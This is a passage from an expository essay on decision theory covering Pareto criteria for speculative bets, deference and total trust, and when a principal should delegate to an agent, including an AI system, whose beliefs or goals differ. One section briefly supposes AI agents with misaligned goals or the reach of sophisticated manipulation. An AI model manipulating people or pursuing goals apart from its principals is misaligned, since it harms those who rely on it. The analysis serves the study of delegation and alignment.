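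The shared belief can also be one that everybody rejects. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart can each keep 2 for certain or invest it together. The investment returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in the first state, the reverse in the second, and 4 to each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both invest. No weighted average of their beliefs would lead both to invest, but the investment passes the test because a shared belief that gave the third state enough weight would. Gilboa and colleagues allow this because, once we know that somebody is wrong, we cannot rule out that everybody is.

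In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) consider a much stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change whichever person's belief is used to evaluate it. None of the four changes in the table passes, because each would leave at least one partner worse off at Ben's probability of 0.4. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even the milder no-betting test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

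### What the bet costs under any belief

These tests can withhold approval from a bet, but they give no reason to prefer that it not happen, since both bettors want it. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further. They begin with a bet between Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson. Stiglitz was 90 per cent sure that a pillow contained natural down, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure that it did not. Each staked $100. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

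Brunnermeier and colleagues consider every weighted average of the participants' beliefs and apply each one to everybody, so they don't need to decide who was right. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one belief to another. In the pillow example, the alternative is for one man to pay the other directly and leave the pillow intact.

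A bet can be inefficient in this sense even if it destroys nothing, because it adds risk to the bettors' incomes. Whatever probability Anna and Ben shared, both would be better off with plain half shares and a suitable fixed payment than with half shares and the side bet. At a shared probability of 0.6, the contract with the bet is worth about $10,600 to the two of them together, and plain half shares are worth about $25,500. The bet costs them about $15,000 in that case, compared with about $9,000 at a probability of 0.4 and $19,000 at 0.8.

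The criterion does not settle whether they should accept the venture. If they share it equally, it is worth taking at probabilities above about 0.51, and their beliefs fall on both sides of that figure. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to avoid arrangements that are inefficient under every belief and otherwise to leave people alone. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work by studying how a planner who fears that people's beliefs are misspecified chooses among them.

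### The right to act on one's own beliefs

Anna and Ben are adults, each knows what the other thinks, and their bet harms nobody else. On the usual libertarian view, that is enough reason to leave them alone. Brunnermeier and colleagues respond by widening the idea of harm to others to include cases like Wilson's. According to his own beliefs, Wilson was taking money from Stiglitz, even though Stiglitz did not see it that way. They admit in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with calling this an externality.

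A deeper objection is that we may be unable to tell beliefs from tastes. As Karni pointed out, choices alone do not determine a person's probabilities if utility can vary with the state. Anna may bet on success because she thinks it likely, or because money would be more useful to her in that state. In the second case, her bet with Ben is like the exchange of fruit. Dietrich notes that some theorists have therefore returned to the full unanimity condition, arguing that no agreement can be spurious if beliefs have no meaning apart from choices.

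Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. People ask experts for probabilities, revise their own when they get new evidence, and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but they don't ask an expert whether they like bananas. This seems right about ordinary life, and the partners can ask each other why they want to bet. The reply is weaker for an outside observer who sees only their trades.

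The two criteria also assume different things about the bettors. The no-betting test applies even to people who satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The belief-neutral criterion requires a planner who already knows, for example from psychological evidence, that some of the beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside disagreements that come only from different priors. If Anna and Ben have examined all the evidence without error and still disagree, as the theory of syndicates usually assumes, the case for overruling them is weaker than the pillow example makes it seem.

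Speculation can also be useful. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe traders who can pay to learn whether their incomes are at risk. One trader's purchase reveals the answer to the others, so each has too little reason to buy the information. A trader who expects to profit from a disagreement has more reason to buy it, and the others may benefit if the disagreement is moderate. If the disagreement is too strong, the losses from additional betting outweigh the gains from better insurance.

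### What this means for the exponential contract

If it is enough for each person to consent based on their own beliefs, the exponential result still holds. On the no-betting view, Anna and Ben will still endorse each of the manager's choices, but they cannot recommend the contract over plain half shares by claiming that it leaves both better off, because that claim depends on their contradictory beliefs. The same would be true of bets built into a machine's policy.

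On the belief-neutral view, the partners pay between $9,000 and $19,000 for their agreement, but for this one venture they don't need to. Anna can pay Ben 0.2 to accept half shares, as in the last row of the table, and no payment between them has to depend on the outcome. For the next venture, though, they would have to bargain again, and the manager could not act until they had finished. With a side bet, they agree in advance on every venture that depends on the same event. An observer who regards the bet as waste may still prefer it to Ben's veto, because at any shared probability above about 0.56, the venture with the bet is worth more to the partners together than no venture.

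If they refuse to bet, the baseline result from the first section applies again, and no division of the payoff will make them agree on every act. They can still adopt a pooled belief as a fair compromise. With equal weights, that belief would be 0.60 under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule and 0.62 under Dietrich's. Both are above the 0.51 required for the venture, so the manager would accept it, and Ben would have to bear half the risk even though he expects it to fail.

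## Deferring to an agent who may know more

Ben objects to a manager who uses 0.60 because he sees no reason to prefer that figure to his own 0.4. He would have a reason if the manager had evidence that Ben lacks. Suppose now that Ben is a principal with his own venture and may delegate the decision to an engineer. He cannot make side bets with her. He does not know what she believes, only which opinions she might hold and how likely she is to hold each one in each state.

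### What free information is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected utility of a person who follows Savage's theory. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson came close to it in 1931.

To prove this, let O be the act Ben would choose now. If he looks first, he will choose the best act given the result he sees. Given that result, this act is at least as good as O, because O is still available. Averaged over the possible results, looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing O now. It is strictly better if some result he thinks possible would make him prefer another act.

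In the engineer's test from the first section, for example, seeing the result before choosing is worth 26.4 to Ben, who would otherwise refuse and get 0.

It makes no difference whether Ben reads the result himself or lets the engineer read it and decide, provided that she wants what he wants and ends up with the probability he would have reached. Philosophers call the general form of this condition reflection. Ben reflects the engineer if, on learning her whole probability distribution, he would adopt it as his own. Good's argument then applies with her opinion in place of the test result. Whatever her opinion turns out to be, Ben would share it on learning it, so her best act is also the best act by his lights. (The engineer already has her evidence here. Whether an agent would take the trouble to collect it is another matter.)

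### Why reflection asks too much

Ben can have good reason to delegate to someone whose probabilities he would not adopt. Suppose there are four equally likely cases. In one, the engineer is certain of success and the venture succeeds. In another, she is certain of failure and it fails. In the remaining two, she gives success a probability of 0.6, and the venture succeeds in only one of them. Ben's own probability of success is 0.5, and it would stay there if he learned that hers was 0.6, so he doesn't reflect her.

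Now suppose the venture gains 45 or loses 55. Ben expects to lose 5 by accepting, so on his own he would refuse. The engineer accepts in three of the four cases, and Ben expects to gain 8.75 by leaving the decision to her. He would disagree with her acceptance whenever she says 0.6, but he expects to gain more from her verdicts when she is certain than he loses from that mistake. He also expects to do at least as well by deferring to her for any other gain and loss that depend only on success or failure. The example is adapted from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021).

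Reflection also fails when the agent is unsure that her opinion is the one to follow. Dorst and colleagues call such an agent modest. Ben might resolve to follow whoever on the board has read the evidence correctly, but that person may doubt that she has. Conditional on her reading being correct, Ben gives probability 1 to the claim that it is correct. She gives that claim a lower probability, so he cannot adopt all of her probabilities.

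Under a popular repair, Ben adopts the opinion the agent would have if she learned that hers was the one to follow. This lets him defer to modest agents, but also to some very bad ones. Suppose that there are two states and the agent always gives 0.8 to the false one. If either of them learned that hers was the opinion to follow, they could work out the true state and would become certain of it. Ben therefore satisfies the repaired principle, even though she would take the losing side of every even-money bet on his behalf.

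### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. They define a principal as valuing an agent if, for every set of acts, her choice has at least as much expected utility by his probabilities as any act he could pick himself. They then look for the relation between his probabilities and hers under which he values her.

The relation is total trust. Write E_A(X) for the agent's expectation of a quantity X, whatever it turns out to be, and E_P for the principal's own expectation. He totally trusts her if

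E_P[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

This means that if he learns that she expects at least t, he also expects at least t. Applying the condition to −X shows that if he learns that she expects at most t, so does he. He need not match her exact figure. For example, Ben's probability of success rises to 2/3 if he learns that the overconfident engineer puts it at 0.6 or more, and falls to 1/3 if he learns that she puts it at 0.6 or less. So he trusts her totally about success or failure without reflecting her.

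They prove that a principal values an agent exactly when he totally trusts her, assuming that the two have the same utilities and that there are finitely many states.

To see why valuing requires total trust, suppose that total trust fails. Then for some quantity X and threshold t, Ben would expect X to be less than t on learning that the agent expects it to be at least t. Suppose the agent can choose between X and a fixed sum just far enough below t that she takes X only when she expects it to be at least t. On learning that she takes X, Ben would expect it to be worth less than the fixed sum, so he would rather take the fixed sum himself than let her choose.

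For the converse, let S be the payoff from leaving the choice to the agent, and let O be the payoff from any act that Ben could choose himself. An agent who is certain of her own opinion knows which act she will pick, and she picks the one she thinks best. Her expectation of O − S is therefore at most zero, whatever her opinion. By total trust, Ben's expectation of O − S is also at most zero, so he expects to do at least as well by delegating.

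A modest agent may expect her own choice to do worse than O, because she is unsure which opinion she will turn out to hold. The proof then needs another step. Suppose Ben expects O to do better than S. Total trust implies that under at least one of the agent's possible opinions, some act has a higher expectation than S. Let t be the largest such advantage under any of her possible opinions, and let O* be an act that has it. If there are no ties, O* must be the best act under any opinion that gives it an advantage of t, since otherwise a better act would have an even larger advantage. So whenever she expects O* − S to be at least t, she chooses O*, and the difference is zero. On learning that she expects the difference to be at least t, Ben would therefore expect it to be zero, which contradicts total trust.

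The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of events. Dorst had conjectured that a version stated for conditional probabilities would be enough, but two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample by computer. It has three states, to which the principal assigns probabilities 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble that pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states respectively. The agent has three possible opinions, under which the gamble's expected value is 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so she always accepts it. The principal expects to lose 0.26, although he trusts her about the probability of every event and every conditional probability.

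### An agent who leans towards the truth

Suppose Ben gives success a probability of 0.5. The agent gives success a probability of 0.8 if the venture would succeed, and gives failure a probability of 0.9 if it would fail. An even-money bet of 1 on either outcome is worth 0 to Ben. The agent always bets on the correct outcome, so letting her choose is worth 1 to him.

Ben totally trusts the agent. If a quantity is larger in success than in failure, her estimate of it is also higher in success. When the threshold lies between her two possible estimates, learning that her estimate is above it tells Ben that the venture will succeed, and the quantity is then larger than she estimates. When both her estimates are above the threshold, he learns nothing, but he gives success a probability of 0.5, so his estimate is higher than hers in failure, when she gives success only 0.1. The same reasoning,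 with success and failure exchanged, covers quantities that are larger in failure.

If Ben learned that the agent's probability of success is 0.8, he would move his own to 1 rather than 0.8, because she holds that opinion only if the venture will succeed. She is modest in this model because she gives probability 0.2 to failure, in which case her own probability of success would be 0.1. Ben could therefore do better than by delegating if he asked for her opinion and decided himself. Suppose the venture gains 15 or loses 85. It then breaks even at a probability of 0.85, so the agent always refuses it. Delegation is worth 0 to Ben, the same as choosing without her opinion, but asking first would be worth 7.5.

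Not every principal should trust an agent who leans towards the truth. If Ben started with a 0.9 probability of success, the venture that gains 15 or loses 85 would be worth 5 to him, but the agent would still refuse it. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal who totally trusts an agent must have a belief that is a weighted average of the agent's possible beliefs. Ben can therefore totally trust this agent only if his probability of success lies between 0.1 and 0.8.

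The agent's possible opinions must also fit together. Suppose three states are equally likely, the agent always gives the true one a probability of 1/2, and a gamble pays 5, −1 or −10.

| True state | Agent's probabilities for the three states | Value of the gamble to her | Her choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −0.25 | Refuse | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8, 1/2, 1/8 | 0.125 | Accept | −1 |
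| 3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | −4 | Refuse | 0 |

She accepts the gamble only in the state where it loses 1. Whatever Ben's probabilities, there is some decision that he should not leave to her. If her probabilities in state 2 were 5/16, 1/2 and 3/16 instead, she would refuse this gamble in every state, and Ben, who thinks the states equally likely, could leave her every decision. In general, for Ben to leave her every decision, each of her possible opinions must be a weighted average of the others and the opinion she would have if she learned that hers was the one to follow. Her original opinion in state 2 leans too far towards state 1 to be such an average.

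### A different belief that tracks nothing

Anna gives the venture a probability of 0.8. Ben gives it 0.4, and he knows her probability before he decides whether to let her choose. She will say 0.8 whether the venture would succeed or fail, so he learns nothing about it from hearing her opinion and stays at 0.4. Total trust fails here because it requires Ben's probability to be an average of the probabilities Anna might hold. She can hold only one, 0.8, so he could trust her totally only if he already agreed with her.

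Ben gains nothing by delegating to Anna if he knows what she believes, because he then knows which act she will choose and could choose it himself. Delegating to an agent with the same options can benefit him only if he is unsure what she will choose and expects her choice to vary with the facts. How far her probability is from his does not matter in itself.

Experts are seldom reliable on every question. People follow a weather forecaster on tomorrow's rain, for example, but ignore her views on unrelated subjects. Dorst and colleagues therefore define a local version of total trust, limited to quantities that depend on the answer to one question. They conjecture that trusting an agent in this local sense is equivalent to valuing the agent on decisions that depend on that question, but have proved only that valuing implies trusting.

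They do prove a local result about accuracy. A principal totally trusts an agent's estimate of a quantity exactly when he expects it to be more accurate than his own by every reasonable measure. (A reasonable measure is one by which each person expects her own estimate to do better than any other fixed number. If he is certain that she will give the same estimate as he does, the two tie.)

A single measure of accuracy is not enough to justify deferring, because an agent with a better score can still be worse at the particular decisions the principal needs to make. Suppose Ben believes that an engineer gives ventures a 0.9 probability of success half the time, and that 80 per cent of those ventures succeed. The other half of the time she gives a probability of 0.4, and he believes that none of those succeed. Ben's own probability is always 0.4. He expects her squared error to be 0.165, compared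 with 0.24 for his own. But if a venture gains 15 when it succeeds and loses 85 when it fails, she accepts it whenever her probability is 0.9, and Ben expects to lose 2.5 on average by letting her decide.

### When the agent also has other goals

So far, Ben and the agent have shared a utility function. It can have any shape, because the theorem on total trust applies directly to utilities, and exponential utility has no special role when nobody bets.

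If the owner and manager differ only in their attitude to risk, a fee can help. Under Ross's similar fee, described earlier, the manager picks the act she believes is best for the owner, and he is content with her choice if he totally trusts her. This fee, which depends only on the payoff, could not align an owner and a manager whose different beliefs were fixed and known. It can work here because the owner expects her beliefs to follow the facts.

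Other differences in goals are harder to remove. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when people should delegate to AI systems whose beliefs and goals they are unsure of. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, though they admit that AI systems may not. In their model, the agent's profile consists of her probability distribution and her utility function, and she knows this profile but the principal does not.

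By their Theorem 3.4, the principal values such an agent exactly when she strictly prefers an act a to an act b whenever he would strictly prefer a to b on learning her profile. This condition must hold for every profile and every pair of acts. It follows that if she thinks one event more probable than another, he must think it at least as probable on learning her profile.

The proof of one direction repeats Good's argument. If the condition holds, then under each profile the agent's choice is among the best acts in the principal's judgment, and this remains true after averaging over profiles.

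For the other direction, suppose that under some profile she would choose b, although he would prefer a on learning that profile. Consider two new acts that give the same result unless she has this profile, in which case one gives the result of a and the other gives the result of b. An agent with this profile is certain that she has it, so she chooses the version with b. The principal would have done better to pick the version with a in advance. The proof needs a set of acts rich enough to contain such combinations. It also assumes that an indifferent agent might choose either way, which rules out agents who break every tie in the principal's favour.

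If the acts include every way of assigning money to a fine enough set of states, the condition requires the two agents to rank all acts alike once he knows her profile. By the baseline result from the first section, they then have the same probabilities, so he reflects her, and their utility functions differ only in scale, so he shares her goals.

To never lose on any decision, a principal needs an agent who is almost perfectly aligned with him, but he may be willing to lose a little. Suppose an agent is ideal except that she likes to be busy, and so values every accepted venture at 1 more than Ben does. The theorem rules out leaving every decision to her. But the only ventures she wrongly accepts are ones on which Ben would expect to lose less than 1 if he knew what she knows. If the stakes are in the hundreds, that loss hardly matters to him.

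### A bet on rain

Narrow delegation is possible despite much more disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will be offered a bet on rain. The bet pays 1 − x if it rains and costs x if it does not, so it breaks even at a probability of x. He does not yet know x. The agent shares his goals, and her probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. He thinks she is badly underconfident, since he is certain that it will rain if her probability is 0.6 and that it won't if her probability is 0.4.

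He never loses by letting her decide. If x is below 0.4, she accepts under either opinion, as he would on his own. If x is above 0.6, she refuses under either opinion, and so would he. Between 0.4 and 0.6, she accepts only when it will rain. At x = 0.5, for example, his own choice is worth 0 and hers is worth 0.25.

At x = 0.9, however, he would want the bet if he learned that she is at 0.6, and she would refuse it. If every bet is only on rain, this disagreement leaves him no worse off than choosing for himself. It matters if someone offers a bet at x = 0.9 that counts only when the agent is at 0.6. The principal would accept this bet because he thinks it can only win and is worth 0.05, but the agent would refuse it. He can therefore let her decide all bets on rain, but not all bets on rain and her own opinion. The earlier example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 avoided this problem only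 because that agent was modest. She did not know her own opinion, so she would have thought she could only win such a bet.

### Before the decisions are known

A principal often has to appoint an agent before he knows what she will have to decide. Herrmann and colleagues study this case for gambles that can be accepted or refused, where the principal assigns probabilities to the gambles that may come up. A decision-maker errs by accepting a gamble that loses or refusing one that would have won, and the cost of the error is the amount lost or the gain missed. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, he should delegate when her expected cost of errors is no higher than his. This is the same as comparing their expected payoffs, because the expected cost is the expected payoff of someone who knew how each gamble would turn out, minus the decision-maker's own expected payoff.

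They illustrate the comparison with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal can open the box and take what is in it, or leave it shut and get 0. The box is worth 2 on average, so he would open it if he decided alone. The agent learns one value that is not in the box, but her goals differ from his. She values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than he does, with equal probability. The table gives the principal's payoff under each type of agent.

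| In the box | Value she rules out | Average of the other two | Agent who adds 4 | Agent who subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | Opens, −5 | Leaves shut, 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −1 | Opens, −5 | Leaves shut, 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | Opens, 3 | Opens, 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | Opens, 3 | Leaves shut, 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | Opens, 8 | Opens, 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | Opens, 8 | Leaves shut, 0 |

The twelve results add up to 23, so delegating is worth 23/12, or about 1.92. The principal gets 2 by opening the box himself, so he should do that instead.

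The agent who adds 4 opens the box whatever she learns, so he gets 2. The agent who subtracts 3 opens it only when she has ruled out the −5, so he gets 1.83. Whatever the probabilities of the two types, delegating can't give him more than the 2 he would get by opening the box himself. An agent who shared his goals would leave the box shut after ruling out the 8 and open it otherwise, which would give him 2.33. The information is therefore worth 0.33 to him, and the difference in goals reduces what he gets from delegating by about 0.42 on average. If he could rely on a truthful answer, he should ask which value she has ruled out and then make the decision himself.

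The paper reaches the same conclusion but miscalculates the agent's total gains. It gives 32/12, but the gains in its table add up to 43/12, because the printed sum omits one gain of 3 and one of 8. The conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) also gives 32/12.

### When the agent has wider options

An agent may also be able to do things that the principal can't. Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach, and they think it matters for AI systems, which might have options such as sophisticated manipulation or face high-stakes automated negotiations. Delegating to such an agent changes which decisions come up, as well as how well they are made.

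In one example, the principal and the agent have the same beliefs and goals, and both decide correctly. The principal faces one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. He leaves the last one shut, so he earns 0.67 on average. The agent faces one of five boxes at random, these three and two others with average contents of 2.5 and 5. She also leaves the −1.67 box shut, so she earns 1.9 on average. The principal should therefore delegate, and he could pay her up to the difference of 1.23.

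An agent's access to better options can make up for serious differences in goals. Even an agent who tried to give the principal as little as possible would be worth appointing if her worst option were better for him than his best. But the principal might prefer an agent's choice on every given problem and still keep the decision, because appointing her would lead to worse problems.

Herrmann and colleagues compare decision-makers who face different gambles by a score, the expected cost of errors minus the expected winnings, where lower is better. This score can mislead because it counts missed gains against the agent even when her payoffs are higher. Suppose Ben, deciding for himself, would always face a gamble that wins 1 and would take it. The agent would always face gambles that win 10 but would take only half of them. Delegating would earn Ben 5 on average instead of 1. But her score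 is 0 and his is −1, so by this score he should decide for himself. He should instead compare expected payoffs directly.

The same problem affects another of their examples. A box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability, which averages −12.5, so the principal leaves it shut. The agent learns one value that is not in the box, and the principal pays her a fixed fee of $50 if he delegates. Her utility is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses. Herrmann and colleagues describe her as risk-averse and conclude that he should delegate. But the square root shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so when she rules out the 25, she opens the box even though the remaining values average −25. With the fee, delegating loses the principal about $27 on average, or about $2 by the payoffs in their table, which omit the fee when the box stays shut. He loses nothing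 if he keeps the decision and leaves the box shut. Their score still favours delegation because it counts avoided losses in an option's favour and missed gains against it, and these extra terms cancel only when both parties face the same payoffs. Without the fee, the agent would earn him about $23 on average, so a smaller fee would have made her worth appointing.

If the same kind of decision recurs, the principal can try both arrangements and see which gives better results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning rule, which converged on the better arrangement when the payoffs did not vary too much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If the principal can make a decision only once, he has to judge the agent's accuracy, goals and reach in advance.

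## Choosing an agent because its beliefs differ

The engineer already had her evidence when Ben considered deferring to her. If an agent must spend her own time or money gathering evidence, the principal must also consider how hard she will look. An agent who is nearly sure of the answer has little reason to look, so the principal may do better with one whose prior differs from his own.

Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, give the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Only one policy is right, and both people get a payoff of 1 if the minister chooses it and 0 otherwise. She can find out which one is right before choosing, but doing so lowers her own payoff by 0.4 but not his. If the president gives policy A a 0.7 probability of being right, a minister who shares his belief expects 0.7 from choosing A at once and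 0.6 from finding out first, so she chooses A. A minister who gives A a probability of 0.5 expects only 0.5 from choosing at once, so she finds out first. The president therefore expects a payoff of 1 from appointing the undecided minister and 0.7 from appointing the one who agrees with him.

### An adviser who has to persuade

An agent may also work harder because she thinks the principal is wrong. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study a principal who makes the decision himself but relies on an adviser for evidence. The decision a and the state ω are numbers, and each person loses (a − ω)². Both believe ω is normally distributed with variance σ₀², but the principal's mean is 0 and the adviser's is μ. Each knows the other's prior but doesn't change their own because of it.

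The adviser chooses her probability p of finding a signal, and the effort this takes rises ever more steeply with p. The signal s equals ω plus noise with variance σ₁². She can hide a signal but can't fake one, and the principal can't pay her according to her effort or her findings.

Let ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), the weight that both people give to a signal. After seeing s, the principal wants the decision ρs and the adviser wants ρs + (1 − ρ)μ, so evidence reduces their disagreement but does not remove it. If the principal sees whatever she finds, a signal is worth

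ρσ₀² + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

to the adviser. The term ρσ₀² is the value of knowing more about the state, which a like-minded adviser also gets. The rest is the value of persuasion. If both variances are 1, a signal is worth 0.5 to a like-minded adviser and 1.25 to one with μ = 1. She expects the evidence to move the principal's decision from 0 to 0.5 on average, halfway to her own view. He expects it to bring her closer to him.

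The adviser hides moderately unfavourable signals if the principal can't see what she finds. He allows for this by moving his decision away from her view whenever she reports nothing. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, and it gives her another reason to look for evidence she can show him.

The table shows an example in which both variances equal 1 and the cost is p²/(1 − p). The share of signals hidden and the losses are calculated using the principal's beliefs.

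| Arrangement | Chance of a signal | Signals hidden | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | None | None | 1.00 |
| Like-minded adviser | 18% | None | 0.91 |
| Adviser with μ = 1, principal decides | 36% | 39% | 0.86 |
| Adviser with μ = 1, adviser decides | 18% | None | 1.77 |

In the third arrangement, the adviser hides signals between about −2.2 and −0.2. She reveals lower ones, because after seeing them even she believes the decision should be well below what the principal would choose if he heard nothing. She hides more than a third of what she finds, but she finds something twice as often as the like-minded adviser, and the principal gains overall.

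If the adviser's effort were fixed, a like-minded adviser would be best, since disagreement would only lead the adviser to hide signals. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none when the adviser chooses how much effort to make. For a small disagreement μ, the range of hidden signals grows in proportion to μ and the harm from hiding each one grows with μ², so the total harm grows with μ³, while the extra effort grows with μ². Halving a small disagreement therefore cuts the benefit to about a quarter and the harm to about an eighth, so the benefit is larger than the harm when the disagreement is small enough.

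Their evidence from real institutions is slight. They report a simple regression in which majority opinions of the US Supreme Court are longer when more judges dissent. This fits the persuasion motive, but difficult cases could also produce both longer opinions and more dissent.

### Why the adviser should not decide

The last row of the table shows what happens if the principal hands the decision to the adviser who disagrees with him. Without evidence she chooses 1, which she thinks is right, so she no longer needs a signal to correct what she sees as his mistake. A signal is worth only 0.5 to her, and she works no harder than a like-minded adviser would. The principal also gets decisions based on her prior, and he would do better with no adviser.

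Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that authority encourages an agent to learn, because she can then use what she finds. Che and Kartik accept this, but point out that in the earlier model both parties want the same decision when neither has information. If they want different decisions in that case, authority also makes the agent complacent. In a version where both can search and any finding becomes public, complacency outweighs the encouragement, and the principal always prefers to keep the decision.

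### An agent who chooses what to learn

Ilinov and colleagues reach a more favourable view of delegation by studying a choice between separate options, exactly one of which is right. Their agent can investigate in any way she likes, but she loses utility in proportion to the expected fall in the entropy of her belief. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two options, it is one bit when each has a probability of 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. Only the agent bears the loss, perhaps because it represents the mental effort that attention takes.

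Return to the president and his two policies, and suppose that each bit costs the minister 0.5. Her best plan is to study until she is 80 per cent sure of one policy or the other. A minister who starts at 0.7 is already close to 0.8, so she needs little evidence to settle on A. In general, if a bit costs d and K = 2^(1/d), a minister who gives A a probability of μ makes the right choice with probability

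K(K − (1 − μ)/μ)/(K² − 1) when A is right, and
K(K − μ/(1 − μ))/(K² − 1) when B is right,

provided that both figures lie between 0 and 1. Here K is 4. The last column of the table averages the two figures using the president's probability of 0.7.

| Minister's probability for A | Bits learned | Correct when A is right | Correct when B is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
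| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

A minister at 0.6 is a little worse than one at 0.7 at recognising that A is right, but much better at recognising that B is right. The president gains from the change even though he thinks A is more likely.

A small difference in priors helps the president because the minister does the studying and he bears none of the effort. The minister at 0.7 stops when a little more accuracy would only just be worth the effort to her, but he would like her to continue. A slightly less certain minister studies more. She studies in the way that suits her own prior instead of his, but this does him almost no harm while the difference is small. By 0.5, the harm cancels the whole gain from her extra study. A minister at 0.3 studies as much as one at 0.7, but leans so far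 towards B that the president would do better to choose A himself.

The best minister's odds are the square root of the president's. If the president's odds are 2.33, the best minister's are 1.53, a probability of about 0.60. The price of information affects how much the minister learns, but not which minister is best. With more than two policies, the same rule applies to the ratio of probabilities for each pair of policies.

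A very confident president gains nothing from choosing a minister whose belief differs from his. At 0.5 a bit, a minister who shares his belief learns nothing once that belief reaches 0.8, while the best minister still learns until the president's belief reaches about 0.94. Above that, the president should just choose A. A minister whose belief is 0.5 would still investigate, but she would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

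Who has the final say matters less here than in Che and Kartik's model. When the minister who started at 0.6 chooses B, her probability for A has fallen to 0.2. The president's would be 0.28 on the same evidence, so he does not totally trust her, but he would choose B too. Ilinov and colleagues show that the outcome can be the same if she only makes a recommendation, although another equilibrium then exists in which she learns nothing and he ignores her. They note that if decisions lay on a continuous scale, as in Che and Kartik's model, he would want to adjust her recommendation. They also suspect that an adviser who could choose what to study would persuade the principal by gathering different evidence rather than more of it.

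### Beliefs and preferences as substitutes

The president could get the same result from a minister who shares his belief but has a suitable taste for one of the policies. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.7 and gets an extra 0.18 from choosing B, whether or not B is right. She then chooses each policy as often, in each state, as an unbiased minister who gives A a probability of 0.6. A minister who gives A a probability of 0.5 would do the same if she got an extra 0.18 from choosing A.

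Ilinov and colleagues prove this equivalence for any number of options, provided that the agent cares only about being right and all mistakes are equally bad. A different prior can produce any pattern of choices that a bias towards particular options can produce, and the reverse also holds if payments may be negative. A principal can therefore correct an unsuitable prior by paying for particular choices, or offset a bias at no cost to himself by appointing someone whose beliefs lean the opposite way.

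An observer who knows only how often the agent chooses each option in each state therefore cannot tell whether she has an unusual belief or an unusual preference. Asking for her probabilities could help, because after choosing A, the minister who likes B is 86 per cent sure that A is right, while the unbiased minister is 80 per cent sure.

The equivalence fails for more general payoffs, where a biased preference can serve the principal better than any choice of prior. It also fails for Che and Kartik's adviser. If she shares the principal's belief but always wants a higher decision, she has the same reasons to hide evidence as an adviser with a different prior, but she doesn't expect the evidence to move his decision toward hers. So her bias gives her no extra reason to search when he can see what she finds. If he can't see it, she searches harder to avoid prejudice, but a small bias does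 not reliably benefit him.

A bias can still be useful when combined with a different prior. Suppose that in the earlier example the adviser has μ = 2 but prefers decisions 1 lower than the state justifies. Once she has a signal, she and the principal want the same decision, so she hides nothing. Without a signal, she wants a decision of 1 but he chooses 0, so she still has a reason to search. She finds a signal 37 per cent of the time, and his expected loss falls to 0.82.

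### When paying the agent removes the benefit

These gains arise because the agent bears the cost of learning and the principal can't pay her directly to learn. In the opening example, if the president had to repay the minister's cost of 0.4, the undecided minister would be worth 0.6 to him, less than the 0.7 he gets from a minister who agrees with him. When the principal bears the whole cost, an agent who shares his belief and gives that cost the same weight makes the same trade-off between accuracy and cost as he would.

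He could instead offer the like-minded minister a bonus of 1/3 for choosing the right policy, which would persuade her to find out which it is. If the bonus costs him as much as she values it, he is left with 0.67, so it isn't worth paying. If finding out cost her only 0.35, a bonus of 1/6 would be enough and he would keep 0.83, but he would still get 1 from the undecided minister without any bonus. In the model with flexible learning, Ilinov and colleagues find that such a bonus can benefit the principal when the agent's prior is moderately far from the ideal one, but not when her prior is ideal or the same as the principal's.

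An adviser who disagrees with the principal may also need a higher wage to take the job, since she works harder and dislikes many of his decisions. Che and Kartik show that some disagreement is still worth paying for if the principal cares more about good decisions, relative to money, than advisers do, or if advisers expect him to hire someone closer to his own view when they refuse. Both papers assume that he knows each candidate's prior, but candidates who want the job might misstate theirs.

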